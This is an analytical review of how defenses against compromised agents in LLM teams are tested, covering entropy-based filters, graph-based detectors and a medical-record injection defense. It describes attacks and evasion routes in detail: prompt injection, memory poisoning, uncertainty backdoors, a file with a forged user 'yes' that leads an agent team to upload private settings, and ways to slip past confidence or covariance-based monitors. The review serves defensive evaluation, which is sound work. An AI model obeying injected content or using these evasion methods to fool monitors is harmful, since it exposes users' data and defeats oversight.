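A token's entropy is 0.69 when two candidates are equally likely and 0.06 when one has a 99% probability and a single rival has the rest. Because the score averages only the most uncertain tokens in a message, a few uncertain words can expose a malicious message that is long and otherwise fluent. An embedding of the whole message would largely average out those words. The filter gained 9.0 points under Benign Wrapper and 26.2 under Slow Drift, although in principle this scoring should help most against mostly honest messages.

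In all nine rows above, the filter raises accuracy under attack by 6 to 19 points and beats G-Safeguard. Without an attack, its accuracy ranges from 2.0 points below the undefended team's to 7.0 points above it. The 7.0-point gain comes from GPT-4o-mini on BBH, where G-Safeguard and GUARDIAN also gain 5.0 and 5.5 points. Three such different defenses probably didn't all improve an unattacked team by that much, so the undefended run may have scored low by chance. The paper doesn't report how many honest messages the filter withholds. It also doesn't report whether these results come from withholding messages or from attaching a score to them.

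*Injecting Falsehoods* (2025) provides independent support for the basic idea. It feeds false information to single models and finds that they are more uncertain when they give a wrong answer than when they resist. In a team, both the attackers and misled honest agents, such as agents 4 and 5, would show this higher uncertainty. Withholding the misled agents' messages could slow the spread of C, but a test that labels agents as honest or malicious would count it as a false positive.

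Uncertainty also depends on the agent's job. Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026), in *The Confident Liar*, had one GPT-4o-mini agent argue for an essay's score and another criticize the argument. Through the middle of the responses, the critic's tokens had an average probability about 0.05 lower than the other agent's. Confidence was also a weaker signal of serious reasoning failures, such as invented evidence, for the critic (AUC 63%) than for the other agent (80%). These results cover only one task and one model, but they suggest that a single team-wide threshold would block honest critics first. A software team's reviewer may need its own threshold, set on its own attack-free messages.

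Thresholds can also fail to carry over between tasks. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) set thresholds for 19 uncertainty methods so that each would catch a chosen share of wrong answers. For average entropy on Llama 3 8B, the share of wrong trivia answers caught missed the target by about 3 percentage points when the threshold was set on similar questions, and by about 10 when it was set on the math problems in GSM8K.

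The version of the filter that attaches scores to messages relies on agents following their instructions. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) warns that when an agent expresses confidence, other agents won't necessarily use that information appropriately, and it trains them to do so with reinforcement learning. The agents in that paper state their own scores, but an agent could ignore a computed score just as easily.

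The filter also needs reliable token probabilities. For GPT-4o-mini, Zhang and colleagues used those the service returned. An attacker who writes the compromised agent's messages directly, or runs its model, could supply false probabilities. The defender could instead run the finished text through its own copy of the model, but this would measure how probable the text is under an honest model. Zhang and colleagues test the uncertainty of the model that wrote the message, so their results don't apply to that variant.

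### Why the signals fade

Both signals get weaker as the discussion continues. These are the AUCs averaged over the three new attacks, with and without withholding low-confidence messages.

| Round | Embedding, nothing withheld | Confidence, nothing withheld | Embedding, with filter | Confidence, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 83% | 62% | 84% |
| 2 | 52% | 66% | 58% | 80% |
| 3 | 50% | 55% | 55% | 75% |

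By round three, confidence is almost as poor as the embedding at distinguishing malicious messages from honest ones, unless the filter has been running from the start. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to honest agents repeating what the attackers wrote, which makes the two groups' messages more alike.

Part of such a decline would occur even with a detector that recognized false content perfectly. If a detector in the eight-agent example gives every argument for C the same high suspicion score and every other message a low one, it ranks all 15 pairs correctly on the first answers. After round 1, agent 5 also argues for C and ties with the three attackers. Each tie counts as half correct, so the AUC falls to 90%. It drops to 80% when agent 4 switches and to 70% when agent 3 does. The detector still spots arguments for C equally well, but agents 3, 4 and 5 are still labeled honest.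 A tester can separate this effect from a real decline in detection by also labeling each message according to whether it repeats the attacker's claim.

Under the obvious attack, the embedding AUC falls only from 94% to 90% over three rounds, even though that attack does the most damage. If the score mainly reflected which answer an agent supports, it should have fallen further as honest agents switched to the attackers' answer. It more likely reflects the attackers' writing style, which honest agents don't pick up when they switch. This supports Zhang and colleagues' original suspicion about the older tests fairly well.

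The signals fade faster when agents read more of one another's messages. Zhang and colleagues add up the AUC over the rounds and get 2.40 in the sparsest random graph, 2.30 in a chain, 2.05 in a star and 1.45 in a fully connected team, where every agent reads every other agent's messages. If the total covers three rounds, guessing would score 1.5, so the detector has no useful signal on average in the fully connected team. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether these figures describe embeddings or confidence.

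The timing in dense graphs is also puzzling, because the AUC is already below the researchers' cutoff in round one, even though, according to the appendix, agents write their round-one messages before reading anyone else's. Either the round count starts after a first exchange, or the score uses information from neighboring agents. A defender needs to know which is true to decide how early to intervene.

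### An attacker who targets confidence

All three new attacks target the embeddings, and neither the paper nor its appendix tests an attacker who tries to raise the confidence score. The confidence filter has therefore passed a test much like the one G-Safeguard passed earlier, against attackers who were not trying to evade it. Xu and colleagues likewise leave for future work attacks that gradually shift a model's activations.

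Confident wording alone is apparently not enough to get past the filter. The obvious attackers are instructed to use confident language, yet the confidence signal still separates them from honest agents with an AUC of 91% in round one. A model can write an assertive sentence while spreading probability across several possible continuations.

But an added instruction can shift the underlying probabilities too. Bakman and colleagues used a short one intended to make models overconfident, and most of the 19 methods became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. On GPT-4o-mini, where an automated search chose the wording, methods based on token probabilities declined the most. Methods that compare several sampled answers declined less, though they would multiply the computation needed to check each message. The experiment involved single models answering questions, so the size of the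 effect on a team is unknown.

An attacker who can retrain the model can also change how uncertain it appears. In *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) altered four models so that a hidden trigger in the question changed their uncertainty but not their chosen answer. With a simple text trigger, this worked in 97% to 100% of cases. The attack only raised uncertainty, which wouldn't help a compromised agent pass the filter, but it could make honest agents on the same altered model look unreliable, so that the filter blocks their messages.

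A tester can look for a weakness in the filter before designing a new attack. The backbone model will give some wrong answers confidently without being told to, such as common misconceptions. The tester can query the model alone on each question, record the probability it assigns to the attacker's target answer, and compare the filter's detection rates when that probability is high and when it is low. If the filter misses most attackers when the probability is high, an attacker who can choose the question or the target can already get past it. A later search for new attacks should score each candidate message on embedding distance, confidence and the team's final answer together.

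## How published defenses were tested

The confidence filter isn't the only defense whose published tests have gaps, and some papers leave out tests that earlier ones included.

The table compares six defenses from 2025 and 2026. Four of them (G-Safeguard, BlindGuard, XG-Guard and SAIGuard) form a series in which each new paper uses the earlier defenses as baselines. The other two instead have language models examine the text. The F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged messages that are hazardous, with recall, the share of hazardous messages that the detector flags.

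| Defense | Attacks tested | What the defender knows beforehand | Adaptive test | Accuracy without an attack | Tokens or time | Best detection figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | Prompt injection, tool attacks, memory poisoning | Labeled examples of the attack | None | Not reported | Not reported | AUC 100%, in later papers' tests |
| BlindGuard | The same three | Attack-free runs and, in the main tests, the number of attackers | A reworded prompt and a decoy; the attacker knows the design but gets no feedback | Little change on 60 questions | About 2 seconds more per question | AUC 94% |
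| XG-Guard | The same three | Attack-free runs, the number of attackers, settings for each dataset | None | Not reported | Not reported | AUC 99.56% |
| SAIGuard | The same three and altered messages | Attack-free runs | None | Reported only under attack | Not reported | F1 98.68% |
| SentinelAgent | Hostile emails, files and web pages | Security policies and known attack paths, reviewed by experts | None | Not reported | Not reported | None |
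| Medical-team defense | Text injected into a patient record | That a record separates findings from judgments | One attacker knows the design, another rewrites after each answer | Within 0.4 points on 591 questions | About 8,000 tokens per record | Catches 81% of injections that work without it |

The entries describe the February 2025 preprint of G-Safeguard, the May 2025 version of SentinelAgent, the December 2025 version of XG-Guard and the June 2026 version of SAIGuard.

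Of the six papers, only those on BlindGuard and the medical-team defense include some kind of adaptive test, report accuracy without an attack, and measure cost. The papers on XG-Guard and SAIGuard, the two unsupervised methods with the highest detection figures, do none of these.

Six papers chosen for contrast can't show how common these gaps are. The sample leaves out GUARDIAN, INFA-Guard and A-Trust, for example. A-Trust, a 2025 method, judges messages on six dimensions of trust using a model's attention (the weights it gives to different parts of its input). According to *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, which introduced XG-Guard, A-Trust needs supervised training or prior knowledge of attacks.

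Yang and colleagues cover much more of the field, but their audit of 44 evaluation and benchmark works focuses on other problems, such as isolating the effect of interaction between agents and making metrics comparable. Much of this literature is new. Of the 197 works in their survey, 82 had neither passed peer review nor reached ten citations by the cutoff date.

### XG-Guard: better detection on the same test

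XG-Guard tries to detect attacks hidden in a few words of an otherwise ordinary message. It embeds each message as a whole, as BlindGuard does, and also embeds every token. At both levels, it averages over the team to get the theme of the discussion and scores each agent by its distance from that theme. The network trains only on attack-free runs, learning to match agents to the theme of their own discussion rather than the theme of a different one.

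The paper keeps the usual attack families, datasets and four graphs, and adds DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen3 model as backbones for two of the datasets. It omits the attack-free, timing and adaptive tests used in the BlindGuard paper, although the two papers share several authors.

On this test, XG-Guard detects compromised agents much better than BlindGuard does. How much that helps the honest agents depends on the attack. The table shows the results on CSQA, with the attack success rate (ASR) measured after three rounds.

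| Attack and graph | AUC, BlindGuard | AUC, XG-Guard | ASR, BlindGuard | ASR, XG-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, chain | 77.78% | 87.11% | 23.67% | 21.67% |
| Prompt injection, tree | 75.11% | 89.78% | 25.00% | 22.66% |
| Prompt injection, star | 83.56% | 91.11% | 23.33% | 20.67% |
| Prompt injection, random | 75.11% | 90.67% | 25.00% | 25.00% |
| Memory poisoning, chain | 71.11% | 90.67% | 12.33% | 2.67% |
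| Memory poisoning, tree | 78.22% | 92.89% | 12.67% | 4.33% |
| Memory poisoning, star | 74.67% | 96.00% | 12.33% | 0.67% |
| Memory poisoning, random | 73.33% | 95.56% | 20.33% | 0.67% |

Under prompt injection, the AUC rises by an average of 12 points but the attack success rate falls by less than 2, probably because BlindGuard had already prevented most of the damage. G-Safeguard catches nearly every attacker in this setting, yet 18% to 20% of agents are still wrong, so even a perfect detector could lower BlindGuard's attack success rate by only about 5 points. In the memory setting, where agents make far fewer ordinary mistakes, XG-Guard lowers the attack success rate by an average of 12 points.

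The paper says that XG-Guard's AUC consistently exceeds 90% in all settings, but the first two rows of the table are below that.

**The number of attackers.** XG-Guard always flags three agents, and every test has three attackers. This probably affects the AUC itself, because all 24 of XG-Guard's AUCs are multiples of 1/225. That is what we would expect if the researchers computed the AUC from the final flags instead of the suspicion scores. The attack success rates suggest 60 runs per setting, with 180 compromised and 300 honest agents in total. With three flags per run, every missed attacker means one honest agent flagged in its place. For $m$ missed attackers, the AUC is then

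$$1-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{m}{180}+\frac{m}{300}\right)=1-\frac{m}{225}.$$

Fifteen runs with 15 pairs of agents each would produce the same steps but fit the attack success rates less well. If the first explanation is right, an AUC of 99.56% means that XG-Guard missed one of 180 attackers and flagged one of 300 honest agents across 60 runs. An AUC of 87.11% would mean that it missed 29 of the attackers and flagged 29 of the honest agents.

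An AUC computed this way only partly measures ranking. With one attacker and three flags, a detector that ranks all eight agents perfectly would still flag two of the seven honest agents, for an AUC of 86%. With four attackers and three flags, it would miss one attacker, for an AUC of 87.5%. An AUC near 100% is therefore possible only when the number of flags equals the number of attackers.

**Settings for each dataset.** XG-Guard's learning rate for memory poisoning on CSQA is a tenth of its rate for prompt injection on the same questions, and the weight given to mismatched themes in training is five times as high. A defender doesn't know which attack is coming, so can't choose settings to match it. The two setups may differ enough even without an attack to justify different settings, but the paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose them. It also describes XG-Guard as working across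 attack types with a single trained model, which is hard to reconcile with different learning rates.

**Messages that look normal as a whole.** XG-Guard combines its two scores as

$$s=\hat{s}^{\,\text{sentence}}+\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{s}^{\,\text{sentence}},\hat{s}^{\,\text{token}})\;\hat{s}^{\,\text{token}},$$

where the hats mark normalized scores and $\mathrm{Cov}$ is their covariance, which is positive when the two scores tend to rise together. If they disagree, the covariance is negative and reverses the token score. This matters a great deal in the existing tests. Under tool attacks in a star graph, the AUC is 99% with this formula and 47% with a plain average of the two scores.

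The formula assumes that the sentence score is at least roughly right about which agents are compromised. If an attacker hides one harmful phrase in a message that otherwise resembles everyone else's, the sentence score may be unrelated to which agents are compromised. The covariance may then be close to zero, and the token score would get almost no weight, even if it detected the phrase. Benign Wrapper, the near-honest attack from the 2026 re-test, would be a good test of this weakness.

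In the paper's example explanations, XG-Guard highlights phrases such as "should be accepted as accurate," which closely resemble the instruction given to the attackers. Part of its advantage may come from recognizing the language of a familiar prompt, which is another reason to try different wording. The paper doesn't measure the quality of the explanations, and it acknowledges that XG-Guard sometimes highlights punctuation marks.

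The benefit of token-level analysis may also be smaller than it appears. Without it, the AUC for prompt injection on CSQA in a star graph falls from 91% to 80%. However, the AUCs of the reduced versions are multiples of 1/1125, which is consistent with averaging over five runs, while those of the full version are consistent with a single run. If that run was unusually good, the comparison overstates the gain.

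### SAIGuard: checking messages before delivery

*SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes more of the test. Its defense checks a message before an agent receives it. A graph neural network estimates how the message would affect the recipient and the rest of the team. A second network, trained on attack-free runs, tries to reconstruct the resulting states, and the defense treats a large reconstruction error as suspicious.

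SAIGuard needs no flag budget. It flags a message when an error exceeds

$$\tau=\text{median}+3\times1.4826\times\text{MAD},$$

where MAD is the median distance of attack-free errors from their own median. The constant makes this equivalent to three standard deviations if the errors follow a bell curve. The test also includes attackers who alter messages between honest agents.

The threshold still needs a test on new attack-free runs. Shi and colleagues set it on the same runs they used to train the network, and a network usually reconstructs its training data better than new data. With eight agents and four rounds, SAIGuard makes 36 comparisons per run, because each round it checks one score for each agent and one for the whole team. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, at least one error would exceed the threshold in about 5% of attack-free runs. Reconstruction errors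 often include a few very large values, which would raise that share.

On average across four kinds of attack and four graphs, 5.37% of attacks succeed against SAIGuard and 16.51% against XG-Guard. Much of this gap comes from memory poisoning, where the averages are 3.36% for SAIGuard and 38.99% for XG-Guard. For agents connected in a chain, the SAIGuard paper reports that 39.68% of PoisonRAG attacks succeed against XG-Guard, while XG-Guard's own paper reports 3.67%.

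The two papers probably count different agents. Many of the memory-poisoning rates in the SAIGuard paper are multiples of 1/320, which fits counting all eight agents on each of 40 questions. For tool attacks, the paper explicitly counts only agents that aren't attackers, and many of those rates are multiples of 1/200, which fits counting five agents on each of 40 questions.

If the memory-poisoning rate includes the three compromised agents, those three of the eight agents can alone raise it to $3/8=37.5\%$. XG-Guard's 39.68% would be 127 of 320 answers. If the compromised agents always gave the attacker's answer, they would account for 120 of the 127. That would leave seven of the honest agents' 200 answers, or 3.5%, which is very close to the 3.67% in XG-Guard's own paper. A few other defenses score slightly below 37.5%, so the compromised agents don't always give the attacker's answer,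 but subtracting their answers this way is probably about right.

SAIGuard can get below 37.5% because when it detects a malicious prompt sent to an agent, it replaces the prompt with a harmless one, so the agent is no longer compromised. The older defenses, XG-Guard and BlindGuard, see only what agents write and can at best isolate the compromised ones. SAIGuard's approach is a substantial advantage if the defender can inspect every incoming prompt and document. Replacing prompts wouldn't stop an attacker who controls an agent's model or writes its messages directly.

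If the same correction were applied to all four graphs, XG-Guard's overall attack success rate would be about 7.4%, and SAIGuard's lead would shrink from 11 percentage points to 2. The clearest remaining difference is on tool attacks, where the rates are 9.62% and 17.51%.

**Results on accuracy.** Shi and colleagues count a team's answer as correct if at least half of its agents are right. Suppose each honest agent is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. If SAIGuard turns all three attackers into honest agents, the chance that at least four of the eight agents are right is 99%. If another defense isolates the attackers perfectly but their wrong answers still count, at least four of the five honest agents must be right, and the chance of that is only 74%. A vote among the agents that remain connected would be a fairer comparison.

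The paper says that SAIGuard preserves the team's usefulness, but it reports accuracy only for teams under attack. SAIGuard could do damage by replacing a harmless prompt or rewriting a correct message, and these results wouldn't show it.

**Altered messages.** No message-altering attack succeeds against SAIGuard in any of the four graphs. SAIGuard discards the altered message and asks the honest sender to write it again. This assumes that the defense knows the message was altered in transit and that the attacker won't alter the second message too. A tester should let the attacker keep control of the channel.

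### What the highest figures depend on

SAIGuard's F1 of 98.68% was measured on PoisonRAG, where its precision was 98.36% and its recall 99.01%. If three of eight messages in the test are hazardous, the false positive rate works out to about 1%. If only one run in a thousand contained an attack, the same detector at the same threshold would have a precision of 3.6% and an F1 of about 7%. When Shi and colleagues removed the simulated communication, F1 was still 95.95%, so most of these attacks are apparently easy to recognize without estimating how a message will spread.

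| Figure | Conditions it depends on | Conditions researchers have varied | Important untested conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard, AUC 100% | Labels from the same attack and attacker prompt | Attack family, backbone model, messages that look honest | A search for prompts that evade this detector |
| XG-Guard, AUC 99.56% | Three attackers and three flags; familiar attacker prompts | Communication graph, backbone model | Other numbers of attackers, new wording, messages that look honest |
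| SAIGuard, F1 98.68% | Many hazardous messages; access to incoming prompts | Threshold, parts of the detector | Rare attacks, new attack-free runs, attackers who imitate normal inputs |

G-Safeguard's 100% result now looks the weakest of the three, but later researchers have also tested it the most, including by training it on one attack and testing it on another. XG-Guard and SAIGuard may hold up better because neither trains on attack labels, but their papers don't test this directly. Testing a defense with different graphs or backbone models is still useful, though the attacker's instructions can stay the same across those tests.

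### The medical defense: testing each step

*The Model Knows Better* studies a different problem, in which the attacker adds a passage to a patient record that every agent reads, so there is no single compromised agent to isolate. In a team running on Llama, the added passage raised the share of records on which most agents agreed on a wrong answer from about a fifth to almost two thirds. With the passage present, the wrong answer they agreed on was nearly always the attacker's target.

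The defense runs after the team has answered and has four steps.

1. A small model, the labeler, separates the patient's findings from clinical judgments, such as diagnoses and recommendations.
2. A larger model, the screener, asks whether any of these judgments supports the team's answer or rules out an alternative. If none does, the answer stands.
3. A third model call, the checker, compares each judgment with the findings and medical knowledge, without seeing the team's answer.
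4. The defense removes the judgments that fail, and the team answers again.

The researchers reported how often each step worked on records where the attack had succeeded without the defense. The labeler correctly treated the injected text as a judgment in 97% of these records, the screener sent 96% of those to the checker, and the checker rejected the text in 87% of the cases it received. Together, the three steps caught the injected text in about 81% of the records. Most failures happened at the checker, which readers could not tell from the overall rate alone.

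They also wrote an attack against each step. The attack on the labeler presents a recommendation as a finding. The attack on the screener argues against the other options without naming the target, and the attack on the checker claims that someone has already verified the recommendation. A separate language-model attacker starts from a published attack and rewrites it up to five times after seeing the team's answer. The table shows the results for MDAgents, one of the two medical teams, on Qwen3.8-27B.

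| Attack | Success without the defense | Success with the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight fixed attacks | 26.8% | 3.7% |
| Aimed at the labeler | 19% | 3% |
| Aimed at the screener | 52% | 13% |
| Aimed at the checker | 38% | 7% |
| Fake task completion, rewritten | 77% | 31% |
| Appeal to logic, rewritten | 64% | 27% |

The first row covers questions that the team answered correctly without an attack, drawn from a set of 591. The other rows cover 100 questions, so the 27% has an interval of about 19% to 37%. Some successes may also be coincidences, because the team gets about 11% of questions wrong without an attack. If those answers are spread evenly over three or four wrong options, the team would choose the attacker's target about 3% of the time. The attack on the labeler may therefore have had almost no effect.

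The defense was much less effective when the attack was rewritten. As a fixed attack, the appeal to logic succeeded 38.1% of the time without the defense and 4.4% with it, so the defense prevented 88% of the successes. The rewritten version succeeded 27% of the time with the defense, which prevented 58% of the successes. Some of the increase from 4.4% to 27% comes from more attempts. An attack with a 4.4% chance of success in each of six independent attempts would succeed at least once 24% of the time.

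The paper doesn't test an attacker who both knows the defense and adapts. One attacker knows the defense but writes each text only once, and another rewrites its texts without knowing the defense is there. A natural next test would start with the attack on the screener, which succeeds in 13% of cases, and rewrite it after each answer. The paper includes the defense's prompts, and the defense uses openly available models, so a real attacker could practice on a copy. The paper acknowledges that attacks optimized with access to these models may succeed more often.

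### What a normal accuracy test would have missed

On questions without injected text, the medical defense acts on about 1% of records and changes 0.2% of correct answers. For MDAgents on Qwen, accuracy is 89.3% without the defense and 89.0% with it.

These exam questions probably contain fewer clinical judgments than real patient records, so the defense has little to remove by mistake. The researchers therefore added a true note to each question, written like the injected text but supporting the correct answer. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the true notes raised MDAgents' accuracy from 89% to 98%, but accuracy was only 93% with the defense. On the hardest questions, the notes raised accuracy from 37% to 83%, but accuracy was 52% with the defense, which removed about two thirds of the benefit.

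This happens because the checker keeps a judgment only if its own medical knowledge confirms it. The checker is most likely to remove a specialist's opinion when the team can't otherwise answer the question, which is when that opinion is most useful.

The defense also accepts all findings as true. An attacker who changes a laboratory value could make a harmful recommendation look well supported. The paper excludes this attack from its scope, so the results apply only where another system protects the findings.

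The reported cost of about 8,000 tokens per record, or roughly \$2 per 1,000 records, covers only the defense's own calls. It excludes the tokens the team uses to answer again whenever the defense removes a judgment. In an experiment with two of the attacks on 100 questions, MDAgents had to answer again in 29% of records. This should happen much less often without an attack, so a cost estimate needs separate figures for attacked and ordinary records.

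### When blocking matters more than detecting

Some defenses, such as AgentSys and the fixed rules in MAS-Guard, limit what an agent can receive, send or do, whether or not anyone recognizes an attack. A detection rate is therefore of little use for judging them. Testers have to find out whether anything forbidden can get past the limits, and what harm is possible within them. These defenses apply to agents in general, and much of the evidence for them comes from single agents.

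The attack logs that He and colleagues published with SentinelAgent are well suited to such a test. They report that SentinelAgent detected attacks on an email assistant and on Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose agent team, but they present only case studies and give no detection or false positive rates. The appendices show six attacks in full but omit SentinelAgent's reports on them.

In one Magentic-One attack, a user asks the team to open a text file. The file contains a claim that running a script is the only way to see its contents, and an imitation of the conversation that would follow, including a request for confirmation and a "yes" from the user. The team runs the script, which uploads a private settings file to a remote server. A rule that accepts confirmation only through the user's own input channel would make the forged "yes" useless.

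In a second version of the attack, the file only describes the script, and the team's programming agent writes the code. A rule against running code copied from a file would stop the first version but not the second, so one test isn't enough. The tester should try every route from an untrusted source to a dangerous action, including routes where an honest agent rewrites the content. A rule that limits which servers the team can contact would stop both versions, unless the attacker can use a permitted server.

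Other attacks use only actions that the system is supposed to allow. In one of the email cases, a stranger asks what the user is doing right now, and the assistant checks the calendar and replies that he is at dinner with his wife. A rule that blocks calendar access would also block ordinary scheduling, which is part of the assistant's job. A rule that lets the calendar return only "free" or "busy" would hide the dinner but still reveal that the user is occupied. The tester should report what the permitted answers reveal and how many ordinary scheduling requests the assistant can no longer complete.

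The eight-agent debate has a similar trade-off. If agents could send only the letter of their answer, a compromised agent could no longer persuade anyone with a false argument, though three votes for C could still sway unsure agents. But honest agents could no longer explain mistakes to each other. A fair test would therefore compare this restricted debate with both an ordinary debate and a vote without discussion. It would run all three with and without attackers, on questions where explanations are known to help.
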